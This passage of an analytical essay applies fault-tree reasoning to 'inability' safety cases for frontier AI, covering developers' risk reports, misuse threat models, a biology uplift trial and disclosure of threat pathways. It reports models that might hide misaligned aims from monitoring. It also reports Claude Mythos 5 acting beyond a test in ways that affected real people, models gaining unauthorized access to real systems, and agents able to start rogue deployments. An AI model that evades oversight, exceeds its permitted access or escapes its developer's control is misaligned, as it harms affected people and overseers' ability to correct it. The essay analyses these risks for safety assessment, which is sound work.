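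The reviewers also call the paper's structure clear, its evaluations thoughtful and the decision to publish them commendable. They consider the paper "unusually explicit" about its reasoning and about some of the doubts that could defeat it, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. By claiming inability, DeepMind avoids the harder task of proving that the model is aligned.

DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers responded to the published argument without discussing it with DeepMind. DeepMind could fairly object that they applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the argument had informed one. The argument may have been a research exercise, and DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. But the model card for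 Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the argument, so readers of the card could reasonably take it as a reason to consider the model safe.

### Inability claims in developers' risk reports

Anthropic has changed how it uses inability claims as its Claude models have improved. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against pathways that require long, highly reliable, undetected work, and less against others. In fault tree terms, the missing skills block some cut sets, and the rest need other evidence. The evaluation organization METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, relying partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities.

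By February 2026, inability was being used differently, as a reason to trust tests of what a model is inclined to do rather than as a direct barrier to harm. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is the model's "inability to undermine the alignment assessment", which Anthropic supports partly with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

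Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It begins its case on misalignment with the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on this one, because a lack of observed misalignment is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it.

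The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous aim, and that monitoring would detect the aim 95 percent of the time if the model cannot hide it but only 30 percent of the time if it can. If monitoring finds nothing, the 20 percent falls to about 2 percent when there is a 5 percent chance that the model can hide the aim, but only to about 9 percent when that chance is 50 percent. The same monitoring result is much weaker evidence in the second case, even though nobody has observed anything new about the model's aims.

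Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also separately claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, because its analysis is built on eight listed pathways and any such list may be incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Outside scrutiny of this part of Anthropic's report was limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions.

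### Harm without concealment

Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model does not need hidden aims to do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In three other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a third party misconfigured a test environment.

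Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can cause damage without a secret plan if it is too intent on its assigned task. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe and occurred in tests without the usual safeguards, so they do not show that severe harm can happen this way. But near misses like these can reveal a branch missing from a fault tree, and an analyst who had considered only covert sabotage would have omitted this one.

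### Whether newer models are still below the thresholds

Whether the inability argument holds depends on how much the top event requires of the agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on a pilot assessment of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a digest of the results, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents of that period could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The inability argument had therefore already failed by March 2026 if the top event is "a rogue deployment starts". It still held for those agents if the top event is "a rogue deployment survives determined efforts to shut it down", but developers have since released considerably stronger ones.

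The other important threshold is the automation of AI research, the modern counterpart of the seed AI in the 2016 tree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept its rating of this risk at "low". But the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. This is a serious problem for an inability argument, which needs tests that the model fails. Once models pass nearly all the tests, the developer must find harder ones or rely on judgement. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty that August and slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking skills had reached a critical level.

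In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since developers set warning thresholds below the level at which they expect serious harm. But if a model has crossed the threshold, the argument that its risk is low has to rest on something else.

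METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. A model that falls well short of full automation can still speed up the work of the people who build its successor. METR formed its view in September, based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, before it finished a broader assessment that drew on much more internal information.

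## Misuse threat models

In a misuse threat model, a person wants the top event to happen and uses an AI system to bring it about. Protecting a reactor's pump doesn't make the valve beside it more likely to fail, but a person who finds one route blocked can try another. The minimal cut sets are the same as for an accident, but their probabilities change whenever the defender acts, so it is harder to say how much a missing capability reduces the risk.

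### Attackers choose their route

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of achieving it below, joined by AND and OR nodes. In his example, a thief can get into a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination, or arranging in advance for a faulty installation. Schneier marks each step as possible or impossible and works up through the tree, which leaves two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing its owner for the combination.

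He then replaces the marks with costs. An AND node costs the sum of its inputs, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest input. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the defender raises the pay of the person who knows the combination until a bribe would take $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker now hires thugs to threaten that person instead.

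The same arithmetic shows how a necessary event differs from other events. Suppose a criminal wants to use the company's agent to make the damaging change and must pay for each condition: $10,000 for write access (W), $20,000 for the ability to carry out a long plan (L), $5,000 for knowledge of the review process (K), $10,000 for a way to hide the change (H) and $25,000 for an account that reviewers skip (R).

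| Defence | Cost of {W, L, K, H} | Cost of {W, L, R} | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| H costs $30,000 more | $75,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| H is impossible | – | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| L costs $30,000 more | $75,000 | $85,000 | $75,000 |
| L is impossible | – | – | None on the list |

Raising the cost of H by $30,000 adds only $10,000 to the cheapest attack, because the criminal switches to the unreviewed account. Making H impossible has the same effect. Both routes require L, so any increase in its cost adds the same amount to the cheapest attack. AI can also lower these costs. A model that supplies L for free makes both routes $20,000 cheaper. One that cuts the cost of R to $5,000 makes the more expensive route the cheaper one, at $35,000.

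An analyst who treats the frequency of attacks as fixed can overrate a defence. Suppose 90 percent of attackers use a route that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and the rest use one that succeeds 25 percent of the time. If the defender blocks the popular route and nobody switches, the overall success rate falls from 29.5 to 2.5 percent. If everybody switches, it falls only to 25 percent. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised this kind of objection in 2008 against a formula for terrorism risk that multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on the defences and on what attackers know about them.

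Youngblood and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory prefer to judge cyberattacks on nuclear plants by how difficult they are rather than how likely. A reactor analyst can demand less of a safety system if the accident it responds to is extremely rare. The group argues that a low likelihood of attack cannot credibly give the same reassurance, which must come from the properties of the system and its protection. They add that every scenario that leads to the harm must be difficult to carry out.

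Anyone claiming that an attack is too difficult has to specify which attackers they mean. Schneier points out that bored graduate students will rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, while organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Even a practical measure of difficulty, which was still lacking, would have to be applied with a particular attacker in mind.

The strict single-capability bound fits this approach well, because it needs no estimate of how many people want to do harm. The weaker version, in which the capability is rare, needs more care than it does for accidents. A group that needs a skill will look for somebody who has it, so a skill held by one person in a thousand may be available in more than one attack in a thousand. The probability used in the bound therefore has to be the share of *attackers* with the skill.

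Blocking a necessary event leaves attackers with only the routes that the analyst has not listed, and attackers will search for those. Suppose that 5 attackers in 100 search for new routes while the known ones are open, and that each searcher has a 2 percent chance of finding one that works. New routes then produce 0.1 successes on average. If the defender closes the known routes and half of the attackers give up, the other 50 search, and the average rises to 1. The defence may still be well worth having, since it removes every success by the known routes. But the cap for an incomplete tree, P(T) ≤ P(x) + P(U), depends on P(U), the probability of an unlisted route, and an analyst who estimates P(U) from the years before the defence will underestimate it.

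### The 2024 template for cyber inability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Their argument has three stages:

1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technical person without security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
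2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real activity. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them.
3. The developer tests the system on these tasks and shows that it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

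Every stage also needs a side claim with its own evidence. The list of risk models must be adequate, and the tasks must predict real ability. The evaluators must have elicited the system's full ability. They must also know how well a non-expert and an apprentice perform without the AI, because otherwise the threshold between those two levels means little.

Written as a fault tree, with Q for each risk model and N for attacks of a kind nobody has seen before, the template reads

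T = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ + N

This is an OR gate, so the developer has to address every risk model. A system that cannot help with the worked example might still help with fraudulent emails or malware. The list could be very long, since the categories of actor, target and attack in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* give 560 combinations.

To reduce the work, Goemans and colleagues have developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that fails these tests is unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models. This amounts to a single-capability bound, because it assumes that any system able to help with a harder attack could also help with the easy one. The assumption is plausible when the attacks need different amounts of the same skill. It is weaker when they need different skills, since a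 system that is poor at finding software flaws may still write persuasive emails.

The template includes no inability claim for novel attacks (N). The tree covers every possible attack only because this branch includes, by definition, any attack that is not conventional. For this branch, the developer instead promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the argument if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

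They list other ways the argument could fail. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know about them. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the system happens to do badly. A state might own a private collection of software flaws and use it to train a model to be more skilled than the evaluators could make it. It remains unclear whether the developer has found all the relevant risk models, and they call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the central challenge for such arguments.

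The AI Security Institute expected that its template would eventually stop working. According to its summary of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence in the argument should decrease as test results approach the thresholds, because doubts about the tests and the thresholds then matter more. The template no longer works for the strongest models. After OpenAI's doubts about Astra and the incidents in the institute's own test of Claude Mythos 5, it would be very hard to argue that such models cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

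Developers can still use the template for weaker models. For stronger ones, the developer has to show that safeguards keep the capability away from attackers. This adds "the attacker gets past the safeguards" as an input to the AND gate for each risk model. The institute expects such arguments to need some inability claims too, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

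### Counting the steps of a cyberattack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* replaces the yes-or-no claim with an estimate of annual damage. It multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

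The chance of success comes from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' steps, which sorts them into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between computers inside it. A tactic enters a scenario only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Each scenario is therefore one long AND gate:

P(success) = P(s₁) · P(s₂ given s₁) · P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) · …

To keep the task manageable, the experts estimate each step assuming that the one before it succeeded. This gives the right answer if a step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have.

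Every step in such a scenario is necessary, so a defender can stop the attack by making any one step impossible. If an AI system cannot help with a step, however, the attack may still succeed because the human attacker may manage that step alone. Suppose a criminal without AI completes the two steps of an attack with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. An AI system that raises the first probability to 0.6 and is useless for the second step raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. A single-capability bound on misuse therefore requires a step that the attacker cannot do without the AI, and testing only the AI cannot establish that.

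The steps are also necessary partly because the researchers drew each scenario as one main route. They rejected attack trees with many alternative routes because such a tree describes one particular network, data at that level are scarce, and experts would have to supply too many estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that a "leak" term for unlisted routes is important but sets it to zero for simplicity. This simplification suits a comparison of known attacks better than a claim that blocking one step would be enough.

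To model choices within a step, the method has a CHOICE gate as well as AND and OR gates. It applies when any one of several techniques would work but the attacker can try only one. Suppose two techniques succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker who can try both, independently, succeeds with a probability of 0.44. An attacker who can try only one, and knows which is better, succeeds with a probability of 0.3. If the defender blocks that technique, the attacker can substitute the other and still succeed with a probability of 0.2. The models do not, however, cover how defenders respond to attackers who use AI.

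Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, an attack on a small company with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. A language model simulating five experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. When both estimated the same scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. This may be partly an artefact, because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which left out high values that raise the average.

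In the scenario about large infrastructure, the explanations for the estimates come close to a single-capability bound. They consistently describe the AI of the time as unable to give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but suggest that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. If so, the missing capability limited the risk only until models improved at the kind of task developers were already training them on.

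The method works poorly for attacks that nobody yet attempts. It first estimates the risk without AI, then estimates how much AI changes each factor. If amateurs never attack the control systems of a uranium plant, the number of attackers starts at zero, and multiplying it by any amount still gives zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this difficulty with the same example and says that entirely new AI-enabled threats would need a different approach. An AI that supplies the one skill amateurs lack would create a threat of this kind.

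### Laboratory skill

For biological weapons, the best-known candidate for a necessary event is skill at the laboratory bench. The argument is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the kind that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, so a chatbot can explain an experiment without enabling a beginner to carry it out. As a fault tree:

T = intent · knowledge · hands-on skill · materials and equipment

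The argument makes two claims: no attack can do without hands-on skill, and a language model cannot supply it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

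The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of the process for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main question, which the team registered in advance, was how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

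| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. The difference on cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing) just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It meets that standard among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, of whom 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

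The participants' experience supports the idea that text has limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Members of the AI group considered the models less useful at the end than they had in the second week, and those who used them more did no better at cell culture. On a task that involved choosing and assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner would struggle to notice.

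But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The data on the core tasks are compatible with AI multiplying the chance of completion by anything from 0.25 to 2.6. At the upper end, about 17 percent of beginners would finish with AI, compared with 6.6 percent without it.

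The tasks were also easier than a real project in some respects. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. But the trial may also understate what AI can do. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work, and four hours of training may not have been enough for participants to use the models well. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

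The control group's results may matter more for a fault tree. Five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet, and more than half of the group succeeded at cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This supports the opposing view, that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people often assume. Beginners need the skill, but some can learn it in eight weeks. If the 6.6 percent completion rate is right and beginners succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 would complete these tasks is about 74 percent.

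The trial measured how much AI adds to a beginner's chances of success, whereas the single-capability bound concerns whether the step can happen at all. If AI adds nothing, that is a good reason not to blame the AI, but it leaves the risk unchanged and doesn't show that the risk is low. A developer who claims that beginners with AI lack laboratory skill has to account for the four people in the AI group who finished.

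An attacker may also be a trained biologist, who already has the skill and can judge a model's answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies. A trial with novices covers the branch of the fault tree in which AI replaces expertise, but not the one in which AI adds to it.

In 2026, Anthropic did not treat laboratory work as a sufficient barrier for every kind of weapon. In its September system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones. Anthropic's safety case for non-novel weapons therefore has to rest on safeguards or on conditions outside the model.

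### Necessary conditions outside the model

Access to materials and equipment, which Hong and colleagues supplied to everybody, is a different kind of candidate for a necessary event. If an attack requires a particular material, {no access to the material} works like the missing uranium-235 in reactor fuel. It prevents an attack by anyone who lacks the material, however good their AI is.

Unlike a bound based on a model's weakness, such a bound still holds when a developer releases a better model. It also covers open models, models from careless developers, combinations of several models, and attackers who use no AI. If both a capability and a material are necessary, the tighter bound applies.

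Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of having the capability and a 1 percent chance of obtaining the material. An attack that requires both then has at most a 1 percent chance of succeeding. If new models raise the chance of having the capability to 100 percent, that limit stays at 1 percent, provided that AI does not also make the material easier to get.

That proviso needs its own check. A capable model might help somebody deceive a supplier or find a substitute, in which case M is an OR gate with an AI capability beneath it. Many people also have legitimate access to materials and equipment through their work, so the figure must again describe the people who might attack, including insiders, not the whole population. A developer can test its own model but cannot directly verify how well suppliers and laboratories control access, and it depends on governments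 and companies to maintain those controls.

Cyberattacks have fewer conditions of this kind, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a connection. The most useful ones concern the target. A control system with no outside connection can be reached only physically or through an insider, whether the attacker is a human or an AI. But this protects only that system, and attackers can choose another target.

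The historical record can also limit risk estimates without any model being tested. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. If a given kind of attack has not happened in 30 years and the rate has been constant, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in ten years. Unlike a fault tree, this bound also covers routes that nobody has listed. But it assumes a constant rate, and AI could raise the rate by supplying something that earlier attackers lacked. The bound is therefore least dependable for the change that the analyst wants to assess.

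### What developers disclose about their pathways

To check whether a capability is in every minimal cut set, an outsider needs to see the routes that the developer considered, but few developers publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Of the twelve, only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways.

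Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, gives a scenario for each and names capabilities that would enable it. For example, it pairs the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network with the ability to solve hacking challenges reliably at a professional level. xAI breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps and identifies critical ones. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. Still, Meta scored 41 percent for its risk modelling and xAI 31 percent, and none of the twelve companies published probabilities or severities for its risk models.

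Companies disclose even less about whether their lists of risks are complete. None scored above 10 percent for a process to discover kinds of risk that are not already on its list. Most did not explain why they had left some risks out, but Cohere did. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act or copy themselves on their own, because it considered the studies of these dangers immature. Immature studies are a reason to be uncertain about these branches of the fault tree, but they do not show that the branches are empty.

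The scores cover only what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more in private or less than it promises. The scores also involve judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The finding about pathways is less open to dispute than the percentages because anyone can look for a published scenario.

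Developers have a good reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of every route to a biological weapon, with the hardest step marked, would help attackers as well as reviewers. But a developer can name the step it believes nobody can avoid without explaining how to carry it out, as xAI's five steps show. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. The public could then read which capability a company relies on its model lacking and what would count as the model gaining it. Cleared reviewers would see the full list of routes and look for one that does not need that capability.
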